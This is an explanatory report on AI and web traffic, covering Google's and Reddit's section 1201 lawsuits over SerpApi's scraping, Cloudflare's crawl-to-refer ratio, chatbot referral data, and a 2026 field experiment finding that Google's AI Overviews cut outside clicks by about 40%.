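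SerpApi replied that it shows customers only what anyone can see in a browser. It also said that Google had built its own search engine "by using swarms of bots to scrape the public internet," according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*. Google could answer that site owners can refuse its crawlers through robots.txt, whereas SerpApi kept scraping after Google tried to block it.

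On 20 July 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint. Google had said that some of its results pages contain copyrighted material and others do not. She held that on pages with none, SearchGuard protects nothing that the law covers, and she barred Google from bringing that claim again. Other pages show licensed photographs in a Knowledge Panel, the information box beside the results, but Google had not alleged facts to show that the photographs' owners had authorised SearchGuard. She let Google try again on that point.

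Google also won several arguments. The judge held that a company need not own the copyright to sue under section 1201, that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and that a defendant can break the law by providing a circumvention service without selling it. A Google spokesperson said the court had rejected nearly all of SerpApi's legal arguments, which was accurate for those about day-to-day scraping but not for the outcome.

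Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August. It dropped its claims about Google Shopping and Google Maps and named four sources of permission. PPC Land lists them:

- An unnamed licensing partner, with millions of works, requires "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect its content from unauthorised access.
- A second unnamed company requires Google to ensure that third parties cannot download its material.
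- Reddit, the discussion site, tells Google not to let third parties extract and sell its licensed content.
- Google's own privacy policy, in Google's view, also authorises such controls.

SerpApi (2026) attacked each of these in its motion to dismiss. It argued that Google had not filed the contracts or quoted their key terms, and that a duty to prevent unauthorised access might mean only that Google must keep hackers out of its servers. It also argued that the download clause couldn't mean what Google said, since Google would break it whenever a user saved an image. The complaint identified only two works, photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays. The Ruth picture dates from 1921 and is in the public domain. SerpApi's public statement said that the 1951 Mays picture was also out of copyright, but its motion argued only that Google had not alleged that the picture's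 owner took the steps needed to keep the copyright.

The judge dismissed the amended complaint on 9 November, finding none of the four sources sufficient. She called the allegations about the licensing partner "bare and conclusory". But she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful, as *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses. She gave Google until 30 November to file a third version, or the case would end for good. Google had not filed one when Novaknown covered the ruling on 12 November.

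Even a successful third complaint could be awkward for Google. Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, an internet policy non-profit, said that Google had talked itself into "a little bit of a corner". To win under section 1201, Google must emphasise how much of other people's copyrighted work its results pages contain, and publishers could cite that in their own complaints about AI Overviews.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

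Reddit sued on 22 October 2025, two months before Google did, in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. It accused SerpApi and two other scraping companies of taking Reddit posts from Google's results, and Perplexity of using them. Like Google, Reddit relied on section 1201, and it cited Google's SearchGuard as one of the access controls at issue.

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity argued in its defence that the law doesn't punish a company for merely buying scraped data. SerpApi argued that a system that lets every human visitor through does not control access.

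On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's first defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* summarises his reasoning. He compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for a house's residents. He thought some snippets of Reddit posts could be creative enough for copyright, because the rule that excludes short phrases applies to names and slogans of a few words, not to passages of several sentences. He also reasoned that Perplexity itself could be liable, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity had set up and run the searches using SerpApi's tool.

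He dismissed a claim under another part of section 1201, which covers locks that stop people copying a work after they have gained access to it, whereas SearchGuard stops them from gaining access. He also dismissed claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which he thought duplicated copyright law, but kept a conspiracy claim against the defendants.

The two judges were both asking whether a complaint, if its factual claims were true, described a violation. Neither has decided what SerpApi or Perplexity actually did. Their answers differ as follows:

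| | Google's case, California | Reddit's case, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content copyrighted? | Ordinary results are not; some panel images may be | Some Reddit snippets plausibly are |
| Did its owners authorise SearchGuard? | Google has not alleged enough to show it | Reddit plausibly did |
| Did the defendants get around it? | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged |
| Result | Dismissed twice, with leave to amend in part | Most section 1201 claims proceed |

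The difference is largely due to who was suing. Reddit owns tens of thousands of posts and comments that it wrote itself, and its users give it rights over theirs. It could describe its agreement with those users and the restrictions in its contract with Google. Google had to show that other people had authorised its lock, but in its first complaint it said little more than that it held licences. Engelmayer gave this as his reason for distinguishing the California decision.

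That reason doesn't fully explain the November ruling, because by then Google had cited its Reddit contract too. The judges seem to differ on how specific the copyright owner's permission must be. Engelmayer accepted a broad authorisation to control access, without requiring the owner to have approved SearchGuard in particular. Gonzalez Rogers agreed that permission need not be a written contract, but she did not accept that a ban on letting others exploit Reddit's content authorised SearchGuard. Neither court's decisions bind the other, and an appeal in either case could change the law.

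Both judges nevertheless treated disguised searches as possible circumvention. According to copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), a third judge, Judge Stein, held in *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* in December 2025 that a crawler which ignores robots.txt does not violate these provisions. The two positions are compatible because robots.txt only states a request, whereas SearchGuard blocks access to the page. Publishers who want this law's protection therefore probably need a real barrier, and contracts that authorise their partners to maintain one.

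### What results-page scraping does to Google

Scraping a results page copies a list that Google has already produced and does not alter Google's index. Marketers can use rankings data to build pages that exist only to rank, but they need other tools to write them, and Google still decides whether to list the pages.

The cost argument is stronger, though hard to quantify. Google says SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of automated searches a day, which Novaknown estimates is 1.5% to 6.5% of Google's total of about 13.7 billion. The lower figure is close to eBay's estimate of the load from Bidder's Edge. Answering 900 million searches a day, the top of that range, would cost about $1.6 billion a year at the $5 per 1,000 that Google charges for its own API. That is under 1% of Google's search revenue, which is more than $60 billion a quarter. Google's real costs are probably lower than its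 prices, although a full results page with an AI Overview takes more computing than the API's plain list.

Google's count is also hard to reconcile with SerpApi's revenue. At $9 per 1,000 searches, the bottom of SerpApi's price range, 200 million paid searches a day would bring in about $657 million a year. SerpApi reports annual revenue of a few million dollars. Large customers may pay far less than the listed prices, one sale may require several requests, or Google's count may include failed searches. Google also says that SerpApi's volume rose by as much as 25,000% in two years, so the revenue figure may be out of date. No court has tested these explanations against evidence, because the judge paused the exchange of documents while she considered whether Google had a case.

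The argument about licences has the most support, but it is stronger for Reddit than for Google. Engelmayer found it plausible that SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's incentive to buy a licence from Reddit, as other AI companies had done, so Reddit could have lost a sale. Google's loss is less direct. It pays for content that competitors can then get cheaply from its results pages, and it worries that licensors will trust it less.

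Scraping also weakens the controls of publishers who have no licence to sell. If the gardening magazine blocks Perplexity's crawler but admits Googlebot, Perplexity can still get the magazine's snippets by buying scraped Google results. Reddit raised a related complaint about posts on subjects such as mental health and addiction, which users can delete from Reddit but not from a database that has already copied them. SerpApi replied that all this material was public, which was true when it was copied but doesn't help a person who later deletes a post. But if Google could stop others from scraping its public results pages, it would decide which AI services may use the largest index of the web while running a competing service on that index.

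Scraping has most visibly distorted search data. Rank trackers inflated the impression counts that Google reported to site owners, and since September 2026 Google's countermeasures have put false rankings into the trackers' records. Outside researchers who study Google often depend on the same tools, so they now have to check whether any searcher saw the results pages they collected.

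## Cloudflare's count of pages crawled per visitor sent

Unlike SEO tools, AI chatbots send publishers some readers. To compare those visits with the amount of crawling, publishers usually cite the crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visit its products send back. Cloudflare has published this ratio since July 2025, and can count both crawls and visits because about a fifth of all websites use its network.

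### Crawler requests divided by referrals

Belson and Rhea, in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals*, explain Cloudflare's method:

crawl-to-refer ratio = HTML pages requested by the company's crawlers ÷ HTML pages requested by visitors whose browsers name the company's site as the referrer

Cloudflare counts only requests for HTML, the format of ordinary web pages, and not those for images or scripts. When a user clicks a link, the browser's request names the site the link was on in a line called the Referer header (the misspelling is official). Cloudflare adds together the requests from all the crawlers a company runs. It excludes referrals from Google's own network, because Google loads some pages before anyone has decided to read them.

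Suppose that in one month OpenAI's training crawler fetches 900 pages from the gardening magazine and ChatGPT fetches another 100 to answer users' questions. If two readers arrive from chatgpt.com, OpenAI's ratio for the magazine is 500 to 1.

### The figures from January 2025 to October 2026

The 2025 figures below are Cloudflare's own. The 2026 figures come from SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). SEOmator, which sells SEO software, downloaded them from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service, and downloaded the ratios again on 17 November. The October figures cover the first 30 days of the month.

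| Pages crawled per visit | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Jan 2026 | May 2026 | Jul 2026 | Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 548 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 340 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 138 | 295 | 2,372 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

TechnologyChecker (2026) also took its data from Radar. Its figures for May 2026 are somewhat lower, at 11,122 pages crawled per visitor sent for Anthropic and 857 for OpenAI, probably because it used different dates.

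Anthropic's ratio fell by more than 99% in 21 months. Its chatbot, Claude, had little reason to link to websites until it gained web search, in March 2025 for paying users and in May for free users. *Cloudflare tracks Anthropic's Claude crawl-to-refer ratio* (Çelebi, 2025) includes Anthropic's reply that it could not confirm the figures and that web search was bringing sites a rapidly growing number of visits. Later figures support the claim about visits. SEOmator attributes the fall in the ratio entirely to growth in referrals, but its own data suggest that lighter crawling also contributed. ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, accounted for 19.5% of crawler traffic in July 2026 and 11.8% in October.

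Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew faster than its referrals. PerplexityBot made 0.18% of AI crawlers' requests in June 2026 and 2.57% in October. In 2025, Perplexity told Çelebi that publishers can choose not to make their content public and that copyright law does not protect facts. That defends using the pages but does not address the imbalance between crawling and referrals. OpenAI did not reply.

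The French company Mistral has the most erratic figures. In June 2025 it sent ten visits for every page it crawled, but Cloudflare has counted no visits sent by Mistral since August 2026.

### Missing referrers and pooled crawlers

The referral count is the least reliable part of the ratio. Belson and Rhea say that Claude's app sends no Referer header, and they believe other companies' apps don't either, so the published ratios may be too high by an unknown amount.

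In October 2026, links on ChatGPT apparently stopped passing the header too. SEOmator noticed because ChatGPT also tags the addresses it links to. In the week starting 13 September, 149 of the 274 tagged visits to SEOmator's site carried the header. In the week starting 18 October, 3 of 601 did. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's weekly ratio on Cloudflare's network climbed from 361 to 1,995, although ChatGPT sent SEOmator 48% more visits in October than in September. SEOmator's data come from only one site, but the timing matches closely enough that OpenAI's October figure of 782 is a very poor measure of how many readers ChatGPT sends.

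Google's referrals can also go unrecorded. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Sidebar Links Don't Pass Referrers* (2026) reports that clicks on some AI Mode links looked to site owners like direct visits.

Another problem is that the ratio combines all of a company's crawlers, including training crawlers, which send no visitors. By Cloudflare's count, training crawlers accounted for 80% of AI crawling in the year to July 2025. If Anthropic had stopped collecting training data that July, its ratio would have fallen sharply, but publishers would have gained no readers. Combining crawlers also favors Google, whose ordinary search links keep its ratio low however few clicks its AI features produce.

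The ratio also varies with the dates and sites covered. *Everyone Is Quoting The Same Number And Getting Different Answers* (Forrester, 2026) found published versions of the metric that differed by a factor of 30. Anthropic's highest monthly figure in 2025 was 286,930, but Search Engine Land reports a peak near 500,000 early that year. For Google in July 2025, Çelebi gives a ratio of 9, while Cloudflare's table gives 5.4. Cloudflare also lowered every ratio by exactly 1 between SEOmator's two downloads, which barely changed Anthropic's ratio but reduced Google's by a fifth.

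Cloudflare's average comes from a large sample of customers, but it may not describe any one of them. Claude sent more than twice as many recorded referrals as ChatGPT across Cloudflare's network in October, but on SEOmator's own site, which counts tagged visits, ChatGPT sent 87 times as many as Claude.

PPC Land calls the published ratio an upper bound because the missing referrals can only make it too high. This is true only if Cloudflare recognises all of a company's crawlers. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of running an undeclared crawler that posed as an ordinary browser. Counting requests from such crawlers would raise the ratio.

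Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the ratio because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them, and it has built the ratio into a dashboard for paying customers. Lee and Payne announce the dashboard in *Unmasking the crawls with Attribution Business Insights* and call ratios between 118 and nearly 50,000 to 1 "fundamentally unfair". But Cloudflare has published its method and disclosed the problem with apps, so outsiders can decide how much to discount the figures.

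### Why the ratio does not measure lost visits

Cloudflare's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent can rise without a publisher losing any readers. If OpenAI's crawler fetched every page twice instead of once, the ratio would double, but the publisher would have the same number of readers and would not have had to write any more articles. Cloudflare nevertheless treats the ratio as a measure of how hard publishers must work for a reader when it writes that with OpenAI "it's 750 times more difficult to get traffic".

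Cloudflare's ratio of pages crawled to visitors sent does not measure how many visits a site loses to chatbots. If a chatbot crawls 1,000 of a magazine's pages and sends it one reader, the ratio is 1,000 to 1 whether the chatbot kept 500 other readers from visiting or none. Measuring the lost visits would require knowing how many people would have visited the magazine if the chatbot had not answered them.

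Google's figures show that the ratio is only loosely connected to visits. Its ratio rose from 3.8 in January 2025 to 22.5 in April, while its referrals to a group of news sites that Cloudflare tracks fell by 15%. A 15% fall across all sites would have raised the ratio only to about 4.5, so most of the increase must have come from something else, such as heavier crawling. In 2026, the ratio stayed between 3.7 and 4.3 while Google extended AI Overviews to most American results pages. If the Overviews reduced clicks, more searches or less crawling could have kept the ratio from rising.

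### What 38,000 crawls cost

The ratio is also a poor measure of cost. If an average page is 50 kilobytes, 38,000 crawls transfer 1.9 gigabytes. At 9 cents per gigabyte, a common list price at large cloud providers, that transfer costs about 17 cents. Many hosts charge less or include the traffic in a flat fee.

Seventeen cents is still more than the 2.25 cents the gardening magazine earns from an average visit (1.5 pages at $15 per 1,000 pages). If bandwidth is the only cost, the magazine breaks even at 5,000 pages crawled per visit. Anthropic's ratio was far above that in July 2025, but all four companies in the table were below it in October 2026.

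The bill depends on the number of crawls, which the ratio doesn't show. If Google crawls 4 pages for each of the 30,000 visits it sends the magazine, it fetches 120,000 pages, over three times as many as a company that crawls 38,000 pages and sends one reader. Real volumes can be much larger. PatronView, a database for researching donors, blocked Amazon's crawler after recording about 117,000 requests a day, according to PPC Land. If each request used 50 kilobytes, the bandwidth would cost about $16 a month.

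Dynamic pages, which the server builds for each request, can cost much more. Search results, filtered product lists and old forum threads often work this way. If each page keeps one processor core busy for a second, 38,000 pages take about 10.6 hours of computing, or 53 cents at 5 cents an hour. If the crawler spreads its requests over a month, it makes one every 68 seconds, which almost any server can handle. If it makes them all within an hour, the site needs about eleven cores to keep up, and the owner must pay for them or let human readers wait.

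Some website owners report large bills. Çelebi cites a developer who said that crawling by AI companies had doubled a client's cloud-computing costs. Some of this expense is avoidable, since Cloudflare says that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate fetches pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

### AI crawlers' share of web traffic

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that automated programs now make more than half of the requests to sites on its network. Most of them are not AI crawlers. In October 2026, by SEOmator's figures from Radar, the requests divided as follows:

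| Source of requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Bots Cloudflare does not class as AI | 54.6% |
| People | 35.0% |
| AI bots | 6.3% |
| Crawlers that serve both search and AI, such as Googlebot | 4.0% |

On 2 December 2025, people made 47% of requests for web pages and non-AI bots made 44%, according to Search Engine Journal. If this count is comparable with the later one, non-AI bots account for most of the change between them. The non-AI category may include undeclared scrapers that collect pages for AI companies, in which case AI's share is larger than reported.

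The purpose of AI crawling has also changed. Crawling to build search indexes for AI assistants grew from 2.6% of AI bots' requests in January 2026 to 11.6% in October, and fetches triggered by users grew from 2.2% to 3.9%. The share for training stayed at about 44%. Much of the rest came from crawlers with several purposes.

### How many visits chatbots send

Chatbots still send far fewer visitors than search engines. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026) compiles estimates for September 2026 from the analytics company Similarweb. Chatbots sent 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 sites, and unpaid search results sent 14.6%, or 28 times as many. Of the visits from chatbots, 37% went to google.com. News sites got only 0.28% of their visits from chatbots. Similarweb models these numbers from partial data, but Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of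 publishers, also found a small share. Chatbots accounted for less than 1% of publishers' page views in December 2025, even after page views from ChatGPT had more than tripled in a year, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

People use chatbots far more than these shares suggest. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, counting every question that prompts it to search the web. If that is right, then even if ChatGPT sent all the chatbot visits in Similarweb's estimates, it would send only about a sixth as many visits per query as search does. The calculation is rough because OpenAI chose what to count as a query. The other five-sixths are not necessarily lost visits, since people ask chatbots many things they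 would never have typed into a search engine.

Design changes can quickly alter how many visits a chatbot sends to websites. On 7 May 2026, ChatGPT began showing more prominent links to brands in its answers, and Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* (2026) reports that its referrals nearly tripled overnight. By Cloudflare's count, ChatGPT's share of referrals peaked at 0.90% in July, compared with 0.18% in January. Google's share was 91% in October.

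### A log study of ChatGPT's page requests

Cloudflare's totals can't show whether a page that ChatGPT opens for a user then gets a visit. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, compared these page openings with visits on one site, glasp.co, which has a page for each of a very large number of YouTube videos. Some pages carry an article based on the video and others are empty. ChatGPT-User is the program that opens pages for users, and the study followed tens of thousands of pages it fetched between 27 October and 23 November 2026.

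The site received 0.81 visits from ChatGPT for each of these fetches. OpenAI's network-wide ratio for October was about one visit per 782 requests. The figures differ so much partly because the study left out training and index crawlers and counted visits with ChatGPT's tag even if the Referer header was missing.

The figure of 0.81 can't be read as the chance that a fetch leads to a visit, because about two-thirds of the visits from AI assistants went to pages that no assistant had verifiably fetched during those four weeks. Counting only visits to fetched pages, it would be nearer 0.27. The logs may also be missing some visits from the first three days, and the site's own bot check stopped a large share of the requests that arrived from assistants.

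Pages with an article received 2.43 times as many visits as empty pages, after adjustment for earlier fetches and the age of the video. Other ways of measuring gave ratios from 1.7 to 2.7. Glasp had mostly written articles for pages already in demand, so the articles may not have caused the difference. The data did not support the prediction that ChatGPT would return to empty pages more often than to full ones.

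For 57.8% of the fetched pages, the logs showed no verified visit from Google's or Bing's crawler in up to 28 days before ChatGPT first fetched them. These pages could still have been in the search indexes, because search engines rarely revisit obscure pages. Both authors co-founded the company that runs the site, and they have not released the logs. Even so, the study suggests that ChatGPT can bring readers to pages that search crawlers seldom visit, at a rate that can't be seen in the pooled ratio.

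## Google's AI Overviews and clicks: the 2026 field experiment

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) report a field experiment that used a browser extension to remove AI Overviews from some people's Google results pages. They found that an Overview cuts clicks to other websites by about 40% when it appears. Google could run a similar test itself by switching Overviews off for a random sample of its users, but it has not published one.

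### Hiding Overviews from 374 people

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The study's browser extension checked their previous 20 days of browsing and turned away anyone with fewer than 10 visits to Google, 25 different sites or 10 active days. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 joined the study. Agarwal and Sen dropped 19 people who were paid to rate search results for Google and probably didn't search like ordinary users.

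The extension then assigned each participant at random to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without Overviews. The extension deleted each one as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational interface, for every search.

The main comparison is between people who saw Google as usual and people who saw it without Overviews. The two groups were similar in age, past browsing and attitudes to AI. Over 95% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Pages loaded in about two seconds for both groups, so a slow extension can't explain the results.

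The extension also recorded when an Overview would have appeared, even if it hid the Overview. As a check, Agarwal and Sen compared the two groups on searches that triggered no Overview, where both saw the same kind of page and should have clicked about equally often. People with ordinary Google made 0.63 clicks per search and the others made 0.66, a difference small enough to be chance.

Before collecting any data for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) listed the outcomes and most of the subgroups they would examine, which limited their freedom to look for a striking result afterwards. They had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 they had planned for, so they had less statistical power than they wanted, especially for small subgroups.

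### Clicks, ads and the number of searches

Agarwal and Sen released a draft in April 2026 and a revision in June. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the revised headline figures, and PPC Land reports the underlying rates. All the rates below are for searches that triggered an Overview or would have triggered one.

| | April draft | June revision |
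|---|---|---|
| Searches observed in the two main groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share that triggered an Overview | 42% | 41% |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Fall in outside clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Rise in zero-click searches | 33% | 34.5% |

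An outside click is any unpaid click from the results page to a website that Google doesn't own, including clicks on links inside the Overview. One search can produce several. A search with no outside clicks counts as zero-click here, even if the person clicked an ad.

The links inside Overviews made up for little of the loss. Agarwal and Sen say these links supplied about 8% of clicks, while Radsch, who discussed the paper at a research seminar, gives 7% in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026). Either figure works out at about 0.03 clicks per search, about a tenth of what the ordinary results lost.

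People clicked about 0.02 ads per search whether or not they saw an Overview. With so few ad clicks, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but there is no sign that Google's advertisers lost visits the way other websites did.

People also searched about as often in both groups. Those with ordinary Google averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, and those without Overviews averaged about 5 fewer. The margin of error for that difference runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so the experiment rules out only large changes in how often people search.

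The June revision added results from a second period. After the first two weeks, participants had been paid and could uninstall the extension, but about 60% kept it. Agarwal and Sen then swapped the two main groups. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, people who lost their Overviews clicked more, and people who got them back clicked less. This makes it very unlikely that the original difference in clicks arose because the groups contained different kinds of searchers.

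### Which results lose the clicks

Google put more than 87% of the Overviews at the top of the page, and almost all of the lost clicks came from those searches. In the April draft, an Overview at the top cut clicks to outside sites from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. When the Overview was lower down, people clicked about 0.7 times per search with or without it. But Google chooses the position, and may put Overviews lower on searches where people want to visit a site anyway. Moving an Overview down the page might therefore not restore all the lost clicks.

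The highest-ranked pages lost the most clicks. When an Overview appeared at the top, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, and lower results lost fewer. Suppose the gardening magazine's lawn article ranks first, and an Overview now appears above it in all 100,000 searches. If its clicks fell in the same proportion, its visits would drop from 30,000 to about 16,000 and its earnings from $675 to about $350.

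The magazine's type of business is also exposed to AI Overviews. Informational searches, made by people who want to learn something, were 71% of the total, and 53% of them triggered an Overview. Hiding the Overview raised outside clicks on these searches by 0.26. Overviews appeared on only 15% of searches for a particular site and 6% of searches by people who wanted to buy or do something. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect on either type, but they had far fewer of these searches to study.

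AI Overviews reduced clicks at similar rates among men and women, and among white and non-white participants. The reduction was larger among people over 37 (0.32 clicks per search) than among younger people (0.18). It was also nearly twice as large among people who said they were comfortable using AI tools, who may find it easier to get what they need from the summary.

### The quality of the lost visits

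Google says AI Overviews mainly remove low-value visits. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said they reduce "bounce clicks", in which a person opens a page and leaves almost at once. If she is right, the visits that reappear when Overviews are hidden should be bounce clicks more often than other visits are.

Agarwal and Sen compared the visits on three measures and found no significant difference on any of them. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab ended with a return to the results page. About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds with no further activity. Time spent on the site was also similar.

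The experiment would probably have detected a large difference in quality between the clicks that Overviews prevent and other clicks. An Overview would have prevented about 40% of the clicks made without Overviews. If those clicks had ended within ten seconds twice as often as the others (36% instead of 18%), the overall rate in the group without Overviews would have been about 25%.

The result does not cover everything Google might mean by quality. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Sen said the researchers couldn't see whether visitors bought anything. They also had too few clicks from inside Overviews to study them separately. Google could be right that visitors who click from inside Overviews are valuable, but there are few of them, and Google has not released the data.

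### What users thought of the change

People who went without Overviews for two weeks were as satisfied with Google as people who still had them. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things.

This finding weakens the argument that publishers' losses are a trade-off for a better service. But the survey asked people about the previous two weeks, and Agarwal says in the podcast that they may have forgotten small gains in convenience. Saving ten seconds on a search is a benefit even if people don't remember it. People also clicked less when an Overview appeared, which suggests that many found the answer good enough. The survey supports the narrower conclusion that people did not miss Overviews much when they disappeared.

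The people sent to AI Mode noticed the change, and many disliked it. They rated their satisfaction with Google at about 2.9 out of 5. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, including add-ons that force Google to show plain web links. Those who remained made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people using ordinary Google.

Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory because so many people left. Those who stayed probably liked AI Mode better than those who quit, so the true ratings may be lower. The click figure may be too high, because the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search even if it covered several questions. On the other hand, the extension forced people into AI Mode even when they only wanted to reach a familiar website, so people who choose AI Mode for a complicated question may be happier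 with it.

### The loss across all searches

Most searches in the experiment triggered no Overview, so the overall loss of clicks is much smaller than 40%. Multiplying the April draft's 38% loss by the 42% of searches that triggered an Overview gives a rough estimate of 16%. This estimate holds only if, without Overviews, those searches would produce as many clicks per search as the rest. If they normally produced half as many, the overall loss would be only about 10%.

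The April draft has the rates needed to check:

| Outside clicks per search | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an Overview (42%) | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches (58%) | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Without Overviews, people clicked nearly as often on the affected searches as on the others, so the quick estimate is close. The bottom row suggests a larger loss, of 18% to 19%, but part of that comes from a probably chance difference between the two groups' rates, 0.63 and 0.66, on searches where the extension changed nothing. Using the same rate for both groups on those searches gives a loss of 15% to 16%.

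The June figures also show a loss of about 16% of clicks. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP* (2026), a post on an SEO company's blog, puts the loss at around a fifth because it divides the lost clicks by the clicks that remained, instead of by the clicks there would have been without Overviews.

Counting clicks per person gives a slightly lower estimate of the loss, about 13%. Over two weeks, participants with ordinary Google made an average of about 51 clicks to outside sites, and those without Overviews made 7.6 more on the affected searches. The estimate is lower mainly because the group without Overviews happened to search a little less.

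Overviews appear to have removed about one in six of the unpaid clicks websites would have received from Google among these users in early 2026. That share will rise if Google shows Overviews more often. If they appeared on 60% of searches and the loss on each of those searches stayed the same, websites would lose about 24% of clicks. But Google already showed Overviews on most of the informational searches where they reduced clicks the most, and adding them to searches for shops or login pages might have a smaller effect.

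### How far the result applies

The experiment covered only desktop Chrome, but many people search mainly on their phones. Radsch suggests that the losses could be even worse on phones. This is plausible, since an Overview fills more of a small screen, but nobody has tested it with a similar experiment.

Paid volunteers who are active online may also differ from other Americans. If they are more comfortable with AI than most people, the experiment probably overstates the average loss of clicks. But their average age was 38, and the loss was larger among older participants, so an older sample might show a larger loss.

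The study lasted only two weeks, although participants had been seeing Overviews for well over a year before it began. Sen thinks the effect could change in either direction, because people might learn to scroll past Overviews, or Google might make Overviews more like AI Mode.

Google has changed AI Overviews since February. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*, reports that in June Google added more links within its AI answers and previews of the linked sites, which could raise clicks. On 28 August, Google confirmed that some Overviews now open at full length automatically; people previously had to click "Show more". The SEO company argues in its post that this makes 39.8% a minimum. That may be true for searches with the longer answers, but Google hasn't said how many such searches there are, and no experiment has measured the effect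 of either change.

Hiding Overviews from a few hundred people also doesn't show what would happen if Google dropped them for everyone. Seufert says people at Google have told him that the company had to respond to ChatGPT. If Google dropped Overviews and lost many users to chatbots, which send few visitors to websites, publishers might gain less than the experiment implies.

### Pew's 8% against 15%

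Before this experiment, most estimates came from comparing searches with and without Overviews, or traffic before and after Overviews arrived. The differences found this way may have other causes. For example, Google is more likely to show an Overview for a simple factual question, and people who ask such questions may click less anyway. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used a stronger comparison between language editions of Wikipedia.

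*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

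Google dismissed the study, which Pew first published in July 2025, as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The study did have a real weakness, because the researchers didn't record the pages that people saw. Instead, they loaded the same searches again on 10 and 11 April, by which time some Overviews and results would have changed. They also counted a click only if the next page a person opened matched a link on the reloaded page. This may help explain why Pew's click rates are so much lower than those of Agarwal and Sen, who found that about half of searches without an Overview led to an outside click.

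Chapekis and colleagues did not claim that Overviews caused the difference. A large difference remained after they adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for people's individual habits, but searches with similar wording can still differ in how much reading they require.

The experiment suggests that this problem was smaller than it looked. Among people with ordinary Google, searches with an Overview produced 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, close to the 38% reduction in the same draft's randomised comparison. A simple comparison like Pew's would therefore have been roughly right in early 2026. This weakens Google's objection, although such a comparison might have been less accurate in March 2025, when Overviews appeared on only 18% of searches.

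### Ahrefs' 34.5% and 58%

Ahrefs, an SEO tool company, studied 300,000 search terms and reported in April 2025 that the click-through rate of top-ranking pages was 34.5% lower when an Overview was present. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* says the data came from Search Console accounts, combined and stripped of names. In February 2026, Ahrefs put the reduction at 58%. According to TechWyse's *Google Claims AI Search Features Send Billions of Weekly Clicks*, that figure is for pages ranked first in December 2025.

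Comparing 58% with the experiment's 39.8% is misleading, because the 39.8% figure covers clicks on every outside link on the page. In the experiment, clicks on the first result fell by about 48% when the Overview was at the top, which is between Ahrefs' two estimates.

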